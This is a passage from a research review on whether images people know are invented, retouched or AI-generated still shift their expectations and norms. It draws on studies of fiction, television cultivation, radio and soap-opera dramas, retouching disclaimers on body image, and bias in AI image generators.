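Invented pictures can also lower the estimate. If the five pictures showed cats on surfboards and came to mind just as readily, the two failures would make up a smaller share of what the person recalls, and the estimate would fall to 2 in 15, or 13%. In the model, an extra memory raises an estimate only if it helps the person imagine the event more than their average memory does.

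Bordalo and colleagues found signs of both processes in surveys of Americans in 2020. People who had recently been in hospital for something other than COVID estimated that 11.8% of those infected would die, compared with 7.9% among everyone else. Scientists then put the figure at about 0.7%. But people who had lived through poverty, military service or other hardships unrelated to their own health gave lower estimates, which fits the idea that these memories interfered with their thinking about COVID. In a later experiment with 3,000 people, participants who were reminded of a time when someone had stolen their identity or data rated a damaging cyberattack as more likely than other participants did, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Reminding people of the death of a loved one had no reliable effect on average.

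The model includes experiences "learned from the media" among a person's memories, but the experiments tested only real experiences. Nobody has measured how much an event counts when people know it is fake, so the middle row of the table is a guess.

There is some reason to think that invented events affect how common or normal people think something is. In *Memory of Fictional Information*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) reviewed comparisons of memories of real and fictional events and found them fairly similar in qualities such as clarity and visual detail. People therefore cannot rely on how a memory feels to know whether the event happened. Gander and colleagues propose that people also separate fact from fiction by asking whether the content fits the real world, by recalling where it came from, or through a direct link in memory between the thing and the idea of fiction, as most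 people have for unicorns. The first check would expose a flying horse but would miss a plausible fake, such as a girl in a boat after a hurricane.

### What readers take from stories

Readers absorb information from stories they know are fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and then a general knowledge test. People used claims from the stories, including false ones, to answer the questions. Reading a story repeatedly increased the effect. Participants knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answers were errors that people rarely make without reading the stories.

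This comes close to a shift in expectations that grows with repetition and persists even when people know the source is fiction. But readers can easily know that a plot is invented without knowing that a detail in it is false. Novelists usually get oceans and capital cities right, so it is reasonable for readers to trust a novel's geography, even though it is sometimes wrong.

In further experiments, *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) reports that a general warning about errors did not make students rely less on the stories. Having to press a key each time they noticed an error while reading reduced their reliance on the errors but did not end it. According to Dreyer (2013), who summarises these experiments, readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged. Those readers are the nearest equivalent here to viewers of a known fake, because they had recognised the particular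 claim as false. The figure is low, and some of those answers might have been wrong even without the stories.

Drawing attention to errors without marking them as false can make readers more likely to repeat them. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found this in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, where they highlighted the phrases that readers needed to check but didn't say which ones were wrong. An "AI-generated" label is somewhere between a highlight and a correction, because it gives only a picture's origin.

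Labelling a story as true or fictional doesn't necessarily change how people read it. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) told 1,742 people that a short story was based on either true or fictional events, and this made no difference to how they read it. But the study compared reading behaviour, and people could read two stories in the same way and still draw different conclusions from them.

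### From a claim to what it implies

People who have begun to believe a claim should also accept what follows from it, whereas a claim that only feels familiar should influence only how people judge it and similar claims. Mikell and Powell (2025) tested this in *Illusory implications*, using three experiments with more than 1,100 people. They wrote 24 false statements, each of which implied something about another statement. One was that no US astronaut had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986. Anyone who believed this should doubt the true statement that the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in 2003.

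Participants first learned that some of the statements they would see were true and some false. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether each statement was true, rated how interesting it was, or chose which of two would seem more believable to the average person. Later they rated the truth of the implied statements, which they had not seen. In all three experiments, they gave higher ratings to statements that followed from a falsehood they had seen and lower ratings to statements that contradicted one.

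The lower ratings matter because processing fluency cannot easily explain them. It might explain why related statements seem truer, but not why the *Columbia* disaster should seem less true. The first experiment also included a group who were told that all the statements were facts. Their ratings of implied statements shifted by about 0.35 on the scale of the statistical model, compared with 0.17 for people who knew that any statement might be false. Claims that people had no reason to believe therefore seem to have influenced related beliefs about half as much as claims they were told were true, though both figures are imprecise.

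Mikell and Powell measured an outcome broader than the individual statements, which is rare in research on repetition. But they did not tell participants which statements were false until the end. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a "false" label on each statement, or with pictures.

### Television viewers' picture of the world

In the 1970s the communications researcher George Gerbner argued that television affects people less through single programmes than through patterns that recur across them. Television contains far more violence than most people's lives, so he expected heavy viewers to come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. He called this process cultivation. If he was right, people can know that every murder in a detective series is invented and still come to overestimate how common murder is.

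Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people how much television they watch and what they think the world is like. Across 3,842 estimates from 406 independent samples since the 1970s, the average correlation is 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If viewing and beliefs both follow bell curves, about 53% of the heavier-viewing half of the population would have beliefs closer than average to what television shows, compared with 47% of the lighter-viewing half.

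*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found a similar figure for social media, an average of 0.123 across 66 samples. It was higher when researchers asked about particular kinds of content than when they asked about social media use in general. For television, by contrast, overall viewing is a better predictor than viewing of particular genres. This may be because television once showed everyone much the same things, whereas two people who spend an hour a day on social media may see nothing in common.

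A correlation does not show that viewing caused the beliefs. People who are afraid to go out may stay in and watch more television, and people in dangerous districts may have good reason to be afraid and stay in. In a 1970s Toronto study, Doob and Macdonald found that the overall link between viewing and fear of crime disappeared once they accounted for the level of crime in each neighbourhood. Television also mixes drama with news, so even if viewing did affect beliefs, not all of the effect would come from events that viewers knew were invented.

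An experiment by Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) gives better evidence of how television affects people's estimates. Heavy viewers normally gave higher estimates than light viewers for things that are common on television, such as crime. When the researchers first drew people's attention to television as a source, the difference disappeared. Heavy viewers could apparently discount what they had seen on television, but only did so when reminded. This is encouraging for labels, but the reminder in the experiment came just before the question, whereas someone may have seen a labelled picture a month earlier.

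### Two dramas that changed norms or behaviour

The strongest causal evidence on norms comes from a field experiment in Rwanda by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, published in 2009. For a year, groups in some communities listened to a radio soap opera about two fictional villages in conflict, which carried messages against prejudice and violence, while groups in other communities listened to one about health. Paluck assigned each community to one programme, so differences in who chooses to listen to each programme could not explain the results.

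Listeners to the drama about conflict did not change their personal beliefs much, but they differed from the health groups in what they saw as normal or proper on matters such as marrying outside one's group, trusting others and voicing disagreement. They also behaved differently when the researchers gave each community a stereo and recordings of the programme to share. The health groups tended to hand them to a local official, while the groups that heard the conflict drama argued more and were readier to manage them together.

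This separates people's own opinions from their beliefs about what others think, which people often confuse. A listener can keep the same opinion of intermarriage and still conclude that the neighbours are more open to it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because someone asked how people should behave may also give their own opinion. Participants also listened together and talked about the episodes, and Paluck's results suggest that discussion and emotion were part of the process. The experiment cannot show how the drama would affect people who heard it alone.

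La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the soap operas of Rede Globo, Brazil's dominant television network. In 115 of these programmes, broadcast between 1965 and 1999, most of the leading female characters of childbearing age had no children, and most of the others had one. Real families were far larger, averaging about six children per woman in 1960. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare births before and after it arrived.

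Women in areas with Globo's signal became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. The fall did not begin before the signal arrived, which makes it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. Parents in those areas were also much more likely to name children after soap opera characters. A rival network that relied on programmes imported from Mexico and the United States had no detectable effect on births. Fiction may therefore need a setting viewers recognise as their own to have this effect.

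The researchers measured births, not perceived norms. Brazilian women could see that the families around them were large, so the soap operas probably did not convince them that small families were already common. More likely, the soap operas made small families seem acceptable or attractive. A drama can apparently change what people consider a normal way to live without changing how common they think it is.

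### What a fake reveals about other people

Something people know is fake can still be sound evidence about norms, even when it is no evidence about the event it depicts. Somebody made it, others enjoyed or shared it, and bystanders either objected to it or let it pass.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the fake came to exist. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that most people in the country accept marriage between two groups. A broadcaster needs a large audience and would lose money on a series that most people found offensive, so it is more likely to make a sympathetic drama about such a marriage if most people accept it. If the probability of making the drama is 60% when most people accept such marriages and 20% when they do not, seeing it triples the viewer's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, even though the couple is fictional.

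AI pictures take almost no effort to make, so one enthusiast can post hundreds whatever everyone else thinks. When that happens, the pictures are almost no evidence of public opinion. Viewers will be misled if they treat a hundred pictures as the work of a hundred people. The reactions under a picture are better evidence, provided that they come from real people. After Hurricane Helene, some politicians deleted the picture of the girl in the boat, while Kremer kept hers up. Anyone who saw this could learn that people disagreed about whether sharing it was acceptable.

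A label does not remove the evidence that likes give about what people accept, and may even strengthen it. If 50,000 people like a picture clearly labeled "AI-generated", a viewer can reasonably infer that many people do not mind such pictures. Without the label, those people might have liked it only because they thought it was real.

However, a fake video's popularity is better evidence of some norms than of others. If a video that shows a president dumping excrement on protesters is popular, that is good evidence that many people enjoy such videos and that sharing them carries little penalty. It is weaker evidence that people hold protesters in contempt, and hardly any evidence that they would approve of the act. Labeling the video as fake does not address the mistake of inferring that people would approve of the act because they enjoy and share the video.

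### How far the comparison with AI images holds

None of this research meets all four conditions for a direct test.

| Research | Known to be invented when people judged? | Repetition varied? | Images? | Outcome broader than the item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | Yes | No | Only imagined | Partly: the likelihood of the imagined event and, for football, related results |
| Marsh and colleagues | The stories, but not each error | Yes | No | No: facts stated in the stories |
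| Mikell and Powell | No | Seen once or not at all | No | Yes |
| Cultivation surveys | Partly: drama mixed with news | Only by viewers' own habits | Yes | Yes |
| Rwandan radio drama | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brazilian soap operas | Yes | Only by when the signal arrived | Yes | Yes |

The drama studies have the most relevant outcomes, but dramas are the least like AI images. They followed the same characters for months, so audiences had time to care about them and discuss them with other people. A picture in a feed may get two seconds of attention from someone who is alone and doesn't know who else has seen it. If norms change because people hear a story together and notice each other's reactions, as the Rwandan results suggest, single pictures should change them much less.

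An AI picture's lack of a story is less of an obstacle to changing how common something seems. Carroll's students needed only a scene, which a picture supplies. Dozens of pictures of different stranded children also give viewers more examples to remember than a film about one child does.

AI pictures also lack the cues that tell audiences they are seeing fiction, such as a theatre for a play or the words "Fairy Tales" on the cover of a book. In a feed, an AI picture of an invented flood may appear between a photograph of a real one and a friend's holiday photos. A label can provide the cue while people look at the picture, but they see all three on the same screen, which makes the sources harder to tell apart in memory later.

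AI pictures can also differ from fiction in purpose. Gander and colleagues define fiction as material that nobody means to be checked against the real world, and they exclude fake news for that reason. Many AI pictures fall between fiction and fake news. The girl in the boat was invented, but people shared her picture as a comment on a real disaster. Viewers who dislike the comment may resist such a picture more than they would a novel, while those who like it may readily treat what it shows as typical. Apart from studies of retouched photographs and body ideals, researchers have hardly tested which reaction is stronger when a picture carries a label.

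## What happened when retouched photographs carried warnings?

Women tend to feel worse about their bodies after looking at pictures of very thin models, and in most experiments a label saying the picture was retouched makes no difference. Researchers have studied retouched photographs for longer than any other kind of labelled unreal image, but most of their experiments asked women how they felt about themselves rather than what they thought was normal. Experiments without labels show that pictures can also change what women think is normal.

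### How pictures reset the sense of a normal body

In *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018) digitally narrowed or widened the bodies in photographs of ten women with a healthy body mass index. One group of participants saw the narrowed versions, another saw the widened ones and a third saw the originals. Participants viewed 336 pictures of the ten bodies over about 15 minutes. To keep their attention on the pictures, they had to judge whether each showed the same woman as the picture two places earlier. Before and after the task, they rated the size of four healthy-weight women in other photographs, their own size, and their satisfaction with it.

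The first study had 90 participants. The second had 96, all chosen because they were unusually dissatisfied with their bodies.

| Average change after the task | Narrowed bodies | Original bodies | Widened bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of other women, study 1 (scale 1 to 7) | +0.23 | −0.38 | −0.55 |
| Size of other women, study 2 | −0.09 | −0.50 | −0.98 |
| Own size, study 1 (scale 0 to 10) | +0.01 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
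| Own size, study 2 | −0.19 | −0.58 | −0.65 |
| Satisfaction with own size, study 1 (scale 0 to 10) | +0.17 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| Satisfaction with own size, study 2 | +0.09 | +0.47 | +1.05 |

After looking at widened bodies, women judged other women to be smaller than before. The groups clearly differed on this in both studies, and in the second they still differed a day later. The change in how women judged their own size is less certain. It could have been due to chance in the first study, and it was clearer in the second but had gone by the next day.

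The usual explanation is perceptual adaptation, in which the senses treat whatever they have recently met as the new neutral point. People who stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upwards. For bodies, a simple formula captures the idea:

new norm = old norm + *w* × (average body seen − old norm)

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the norm moves. Suppose a woman thinks of a BMI of 20 as normal and then looks at bodies that average 26. If *w* is 0.25, her norm rises to 21.5, and someone with a BMI of 21 now looks slightly small to her instead of slightly large. If the bodies had averaged 20, her norm would have stayed the same.

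Bould and colleagues suggest that the narrowed bodies had so little effect because participants were already used to seeing bodies like these in the media. Before the task, participants rated the healthy-weight women as somewhat overweight (4.8 and 5.1 in the two studies, on a scale with a midpoint of 4). A few hundred more views of thin bodies in an experiment may have almost no effect, even if a lifetime of seeing them has had a large one.

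Bould and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that measured norms more directly. After viewing thin bodies, people picked a thinner body as the most normal, and after viewing large bodies they picked a larger one. Their choice of the most attractive body shifted the same way. In other experiments, people who had seen photographs of obese men judged an overweight man to be a healthy weight. These are changes in expectations, or close to it, though "normal" can mean either common or acceptable.

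### Does knowing about the alteration prevent adaptation?

If the change happens in perception itself, knowledge probably doesn't prevent it. People see the rocks drift even though they know rocks don't move. *Visual Adaptation to Thin and Fat Bodies Transfers across Identity* (Hummel, Rudolf and colleagues, 2012) suggests the same. The researchers photographed 16 women and used software to distort each woman's picture in steps, making 21 versions of her body. According to Bould and colleagues, women in this line of research who had looked at thinned pictures of themselves or of others then picked a thinned picture of themselves as the accurate one. A woman choosing between versions of her own body must realise that most of them are altered. But the sample was very small, and the experiment had no comparison group of women who were unaware of the alteration.

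Bould and colleagues didn't tell participants that the photographs were altered or check whether the pictures looked realistic. Participants rated other women on a scale from slightly underweight to slightly overweight, so some may have changed how they used the scale rather than what they saw. People might be able to correct for that if they knew a computer had stretched the bodies. Repeating the 15-minute task with a label on every altered photograph would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

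### What the labels did

Researchers have mostly tested whether labels stop thin models from making women feel worse. In an early trial, the psychologist Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed magazine fashion photographs to 102 students. Those who saw a warning label were less dissatisfied with their bodies than those who saw none, whether the label disclosed only that the picture had been altered or also explained how, but their mood was no better.

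Later experiments rarely repeated this success. Tiggemann (2012) reports two in which labels brought no benefit. McComb and Mills (2020), in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers*, searched for experiments published up to February 2019 and found 15. According to York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don't solve problem of negative body image* (2019), labels did not reduce the dissatisfaction that followed thin images in 11 of these experiments. In three they did, with medium-sized effects, and in one they increased it. Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers (2020), in *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image*, a meta-analysis of this research, also describe the findings as divergent.

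A tally gives small experiments as much weight as large ones, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements* (2018) describes a trial in which 340 female students saw 15 advertisements with either no label or one of four kinds. None of the labels helped. But with about 68 women in each group, the 95% interval around a difference between two groups would extend roughly 0.34 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations.

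In a larger test, Blomquist, Pate and colleagues (*Evidence-based policy solutions to prevent eating disorders*, 2022) showed 20 fashion advertisements to 872 adult women. Each woman saw them with no label, a general notice of digital alteration, a health warning, a label about the model's weight, or a label about the model's facial features and cosmetics. Body dissatisfaction rose in all five groups. With about 174 women per group, the margin of error for a difference between groups shrinks to roughly 0.21 standard deviations, so a small benefit from labels is possible but a medium one is unlikely.

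In this trial, women who remembered the labels were less satisfied with their bodies than women who saw no labels. Remembering the labels may not have caused this difference, since the women who looked most closely at the models may also have been the most likely to remember the labels.

Other experiments give better evidence that labels can backfire. *Altered Images* (MacCallum and Widdows, 2016) describes one in which women learned about digital enhancement and then saw labelled photographs of models in swimsuits. They had a stronger desire to look like the models than women who saw the same photographs without this information. In another, retouched photographs of ordinary young adults lowered teenagers' physical self-esteem only if the researchers disclosed the retouching.

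In a third experiment, negative thoughts came to mind more easily after people saw one photograph of a thin model with a disclaimer. The same thing happened when they saw the photograph again, without the disclaimer, two weeks and two months later. The label seems to have had a lasting but unhelpful effect, whereas the worry in the research on headlines was that people would forget a label and go on believing the claim.

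Warnings seem to harm mainly women who are already vulnerable. McComb and Mills found that warnings increased dissatisfaction among women who were generally unhappy with their bodies. Labels that named the altered body part increased dissatisfaction among women who often compared their appearance with other people's. According to York University, women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a model with a warning than without one.

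However, some evidence suggests that a label can help if it makes people suspicious of whoever posted the picture. In *Illegally beautiful*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) tested disclosures on influencers' sponsored posts with 480 people. The disclosures lowered trust, and people with less trust were more critical of the post as advertising and compared their bodies less with the influencer's. The effect on comparison was indirect, through those two attitudes, and comparing less does not necessarily mean being more satisfied with one's body.

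### Why people compare themselves with someone unreal

The case for labels is based on social comparison theory. People have no objective measure of how good they look, so they judge themselves against others, and the theory predicts that they will choose others who are relevant to them. By this reasoning, a woman who knows that a computer produced a model's waist would not compare her own with it.

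A researcher who has studied retouching labels writes in The Conversation that they don't make women judge a picture as less realistic or compare themselves less with the model. In *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements*, two of the labels even made the advertisements seem more realistic and led women to compare themselves more with the models.

Part of the explanation may be that a label draws attention to the altered body part. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the gaze of 60 women as they looked at fashion advertisements. The women read the labels, and those with specific labels tended to look next at the body part named. Overall, though, they did not look at any part of the body more than women who saw no label. Another eye-tracking experiment, described by MacCallum and Widdows, did find that women looked at the altered parts more often and for longer,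 especially with specific labels. In the group with specific labels, women who paid these parts more attention also became more dissatisfied.

A label also doesn't show viewers the original picture, so they can't tell how far the edited one is from reality. Knowing that would make a comparison with it easier to reject. Babeș-Bolyai University reports that a 2026 review of 59 studies found more consistent benefits from pairs of edited and unedited pictures than from disclaimers.

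A different explanation is that the pressure comes from what a woman thinks others believe and approve of, so knowing that an image is fake doesn't protect her. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) quotes Brooke Bennett, who directs a body image laboratory at Clemson University. Bennett suggests that a woman may know that a person in a picture is AI-made but think that others don't, and that "people are going to expect me to look like that too". MacCallum and Widdows make the related argument that many women treat beauty as a moral ideal, something they ought to strive for even if nobody can reach it, so learning that it is unreachable doesn't stop them feeling that they should try.

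A retouching label may even add to this pressure, because it confirms that someone decided a professional model was not thin enough to publish, which is sound evidence of what advertisers favour.

### AI-made influencers

Labels don't seem to work much better on pictures of AI-made influencers, which may not show a real person, than on retouched photographs. In *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women who regularly used social media viewed and rated ten AI-made Instagram pictures of female content creators. The researchers told only some of the women about AI's role. Satisfaction fell in both groups on two measures of body image, and the groups didn't differ reliably. Trust in technology fell further in the informed group, so those women had evidently taken in the information. However, no group looked at other kinds of pictures, so the study can't show how much of the fall in satisfaction the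 AI-made bodies caused.

*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026), an experiment from the University of Vienna, found that either a disclosure or some teaching about AI-generated influencers made young adults more likely to recognise one. But recognising an AI influencer did not prevent participants from comparing themselves unfavourably with it, and those who made such comparisons tended to report lower well-being. The researchers randomly assigned the disclosure and the teaching but not the comparisons, so people who already felt low may have compared themselves more. Participants who felt well informed after the teaching reported higher well-being.

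This is better evidence about known fakes than most of the fashion research, because it separates people who recognised the fake from people who only had the chance to. It also fits Long and colleagues' finding that an AI caption lowered people's opinion of a portrait but not, on average, their opinion of the person in it.

*Beyond the Label* (Mauer, 2026) found similar results with retouched pictures of real influencers. In an online experiment in Germany, people compared themselves with the influencers whether or not the pictures were labelled, and the comparison hurt their body image. In focus groups, young Romanians and Germans knew that influencers often retouch their pictures but compared themselves anyway. *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students* (Kaplan, 2025) compared pictures of celebrities, AI-made celebrities and travel scenes and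 found no significant effect, but it had only 125 students across four groups.

### From self-image to judgements of others

People's satisfaction with their own bodies is an imperfect guide to what they expect bodies to look like. A woman can feel worse about her waist without thinking that thin waists have become more common, or change her idea of a normal waist without caring about her own. Most of the label trials also lasted a single session and did not vary how often people saw the pictures, so they can't show whether a labelled picture has more influence on the twentieth viewing than on the first.

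In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) looked instead at how people judge others. They asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Depending on the group, eight of the applications had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-made faces chosen for their attractiveness. These were mixed with applications from 12 real candidates, which were the same for everyone. Participants who saw the AI-made faces wanted to interview 72.5% of the real candidates, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates as slightly less hireable and less trustworthy.

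The participants may have known that the faces were AI-made, since people in an earlier part of the research could generally tell, but nobody told them or asked them. This is therefore not a test of images known to be fake. The statistical evidence is modest for interviews (p = 0.037) and hireability (p = 0.042), though stronger for trustworthiness (p = 0.007). The retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin. The AI-made faces were rated far more attractive than the ordinary photographs (an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99), so their attractiveness may have mattered more than their origin.

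Alvero and colleagues had people rate faces from 23 image generators. On average, people rated every generator's faces more attractive than photographs of real people, even though none of the prompts mentioned looks.

### The laws in Israel, France and Norway

Some governments made labels compulsory while the evidence was still thin. Israel's 2012 law requires labels on retouched images and, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*, bans models with a BMI below 18.5. France followed in 2017, but Mauer notes that its rule covers traditional media and not social media. Norway's parliament voted 72 to 15 for a broader law in 2021. Anyone who publishes a promotional post there, including influencers and celebrities who earn money from their posts, must disclose changes to a body's shape, size or skin. Australia has only a voluntary code, and Pfeuffer and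 colleagues list proposals in the United States and Britain that had not become law.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation that compares people's body image before and after any of these laws. The experiments are a poor substitute because they show the same picture with and without a label, but a law can also change the picture. An advertiser who would have to admit to slimming a model's waist may leave it alone, and viewers would then see a more ordinary body with no label. Israel's ban on very thin models does not depend on viewers noticing a label. An evaluation would therefore need to measure how thin the models in advertisements are, how many of the pictures are retouched, and how viewers feel about themselves.

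## Can the volume of AI images shift a whole population's expectations?

The volume of AI images could shift a whole population's expectations, but nobody has shown that it does. In short experiments, pictures that researchers openly described as AI-made changed people's ideas about who works in a profession. But those participants had to look at the pictures, and they answered questions within minutes of seeing them. Any effect on people who scroll past such pictures for years would depend on how many they see and how long each one's influence lasts, and good figures on both are scarce.

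### A simple model

In the earlier flood example, five invented pictures were enough to change an estimate based on memory. This model adds volume and forgotten labels. Its numbers are also invented and only illustrate how the two combine.

Suppose a woman has seen 1,000 real pictures of farmers, and 100 of those farmers wore straw hats. She then sees 1,000 AI-made pictures of farmers, and 500 of those wear straw hats. She knows nothing else about what farmers wear, so she estimates from the pictures she remembers. If each AI picture counts for a fraction *w* of a real one, then

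share she expects = (100 + 500 × *w*) ÷ (1,000 + 1,000 × *w*)

| How much the AI pictures count | Average *w* | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| A tenth as much as real pictures | 0.1 | 150 ÷ 1,100 | 13.6% |
| A tenth if she remembers the label, in full if she doesn't | 0.64 | 420 ÷ 1,640 | 25.6% |
| As much as real pictures | 1 | 600 ÷ 2,000 | 30% |

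In the third row, every AI picture has a label. She notices 80% of the labels and later remembers half of those, so she knows that 400 pictures are fake, and the other 600 seem real to her. Together, the AI pictures count as much as 400 × 0.1 + 600 = 640 real pictures, half of them with straw hats.

Almost all of the shift in that row comes from the 600 pictures whose labels she missed or forgot. If she ignored the 400 remembered fakes, her estimate would still be 25%. It would be 24.2% if she noticed every label but still forgot half of them, and 18.8% if she remembered every label she noticed. With these numbers, forgetting labels shifts her estimate more than overlooking them does. People are also poor at recalling where an image came from.

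Discounting fakes also protects her less as their number grows. If she gives each AI picture a tenth of the weight of a real one, 1,000 AI pictures raise her estimate to 13.6%, and 10,000 raise it to 30%, the same as 1,000 that she believed were real. Her estimate stays at 10% regardless of the number only if she gives known fakes no weight.

However, her estimate could not rise above 50%, the share of AI farmers wearing straw hats, no matter how many AI pictures she saw. If only 10% of the AI farmers had worn one, her estimate would not have moved. Volume therefore matters only when AI pictures differ from what people have already seen.

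The model treats every picture as a separate memory, although the thousandth picture of a farmer is probably less memorable than the tenth. It also assumes that the woman depends entirely on labels, but she might recognise some fakes without them. The evidence on how well people can do this is mixed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study in which people did no better than chance at telling AI portraits from photographs, and training barely helped. But when Alvero and colleagues asked people to classify the eight AI faces from their hiring experiment, 100 of 126 judgements were correct. Those people knew that some faces were fake and earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had more reason to look closely than someone scrolling through a feed. The faces' unusual attractiveness may also have made them easier to spot.

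### Do AI pictures differ from the pictures people already see?

Image generators can show some groups more or less often than their training pictures do, though not always in the direction one might expect. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, asked Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, for 10,000 versions of "a photo of a person". Men appeared in 65% of the results, although men and women appeared equally often in a sample of the online pictures used to train the generator. White people appeared in 47% of the results, compared with 63% of the people in that sample.

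The pictures people saw before AI were already a skewed sample of the world. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of thousands of social roles. For the 685 occupations they could match with official US statistics, the pictures averaged 57.5% men and the statistics 54% (0.15 and 0.08 on the paper's scale from −1, all women, to 1, all men). A large volume of AI pictures would therefore change expectations only where they are skewed differently from the pictures people already saw.

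Some biases are common to the whole industry, so seeing pictures from many companies' generators may not cancel them out. Alvero and colleagues used software to score the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators. On both of their main measures, every generator produced higher-scoring faces when prompted for White people than when prompted for Black or Nigerian people. The software may favour White faces to some extent, but the gap between its scores for White and Black people was much smaller in real photographs.

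Developers can change these biases. AlDahoul and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion XL to produce images of men and women, and of six racial groups, in almost equal numbers. So a large volume of AI images could correct mistaken expectations as well as create them.

### Experiments with pictures of professions

AlDahoul and colleagues came closer than anyone else in this literature to testing the worry directly. In four experiments, they showed Americans six AI pictures and then asked them to estimate, depending on the experiment, what percentage of Americans in a profession are White or are men, how many Middle Eastern men have beards, or how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Some participants saw a uniform set, such as six bearded men, and others saw a varied one. Other groups answered the questions without seeing pictures.

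In all four experiments, people who saw varied sets of pictures gave less stereotyped answers than people who saw no pictures. People who saw uniform sets gave more stereotyped answers than the no-picture group in every experiment except the one that asked about White people. The model predicts this pattern because estimates should move towards the share in the pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues describe the changes as less or more bias, but a less stereotyped estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

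AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that AI had generated the pictures and others that an artist had produced them. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that only the content of the pictures mattered. That goes too far, because an artist's picture of an accountant need not show a real accountant either, and no group was told that the pictures were photographs. The experiments therefore show that people's estimates can shift after they see pictures labelled as AI-made, but not how much larger the shift would have been if people had thought the pictures were real. The researchers also planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small effect of the label.

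Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. In the experiment about men in professions, they had to note the apparent gender of each of the six people and then immediately estimate the percentage of men. Some may have answered with the pictures in mind because the task seemed to call for it.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had 100 people choose between faces rather than estimate a percentage. Each set showed six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times. The researchers then told half the participants that Stable Diffusion had generated a set of pictures of financial managers, and showed them the pictures, 85% of which were of white men. These participants saw three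 pictures at a time for a second and a half, 100 times, for a total of two and a half minutes. The other half looked at abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

People who had seen the AI pictures chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the other group, the figure fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. These changes differ by about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46), with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result. They did not test how long the effect lasts or compare a few AI pictures with many.

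People may have been influenced by pictures they knew were AI-made because they thought the AI was well informed. An image generator learns from a vast number of online pictures, so a viewer might treat its output as a summary of what financial managers look like. Another experiment by Glickman and Sharot shows that labeling an answer as coming from an AI can increase its influence. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw another answer. When the two answers differed, participants switched about 32% of the time if they thought the other answer came from an AI. They switched only 11% to 17% of the time if they thought it came from a person, depending on whether it really came from a person.

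Nobody has tested whether the same trust carries over from judging expressions to looking at pictures. If it does, a label that states only a picture's origin could lead some viewers to give the picture more weight. That would be a mistake here, because the AI pictures overrepresent White men. Glickman and Sharot cite US figures in which men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers, about half the share of White men in the AI pictures.

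Guilbeault and colleagues tested ordinary online pictures, with no suggestion that they were fake. In March 2022, before AI image generators were widely used, 423 Americans looked up 22 occupations each. Some searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of someone in each occupation, while others searched Google News and uploaded a description. A comparison group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

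People who had looked for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral, on average, than either of the other groups. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 among people who had read descriptions and −0.62 among those who had looked for pictures. This is partly because a picture nearly always reveals a person's apparent gender, while a description can leave it out. But even among people who had uploaded something that showed gender, those who had uploaded pictures gave stronger ratings (0.41 against 0.35).

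Three days later, the people who had searched for pictures still differed from the comparison group on a reaction-time test of how closely they linked men with science and women with the arts. This is a rare sign that the effect of pictures can last beyond a single session, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive because researchers dispute how reliable such tests are.

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found similar short-term effects with magazine covers and film posters in three experiments with 1,800 people. In one, participants saw eight fashion magazine covers with either White models or a racially varied group, then rated how strongly they associated words such as "beautiful" with each race. The evidence that varied pictures reduced bias was stronger than that for uniform pictures increasing it. The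 pictures were staged, as many AI pictures in effect are, but the models were real people.

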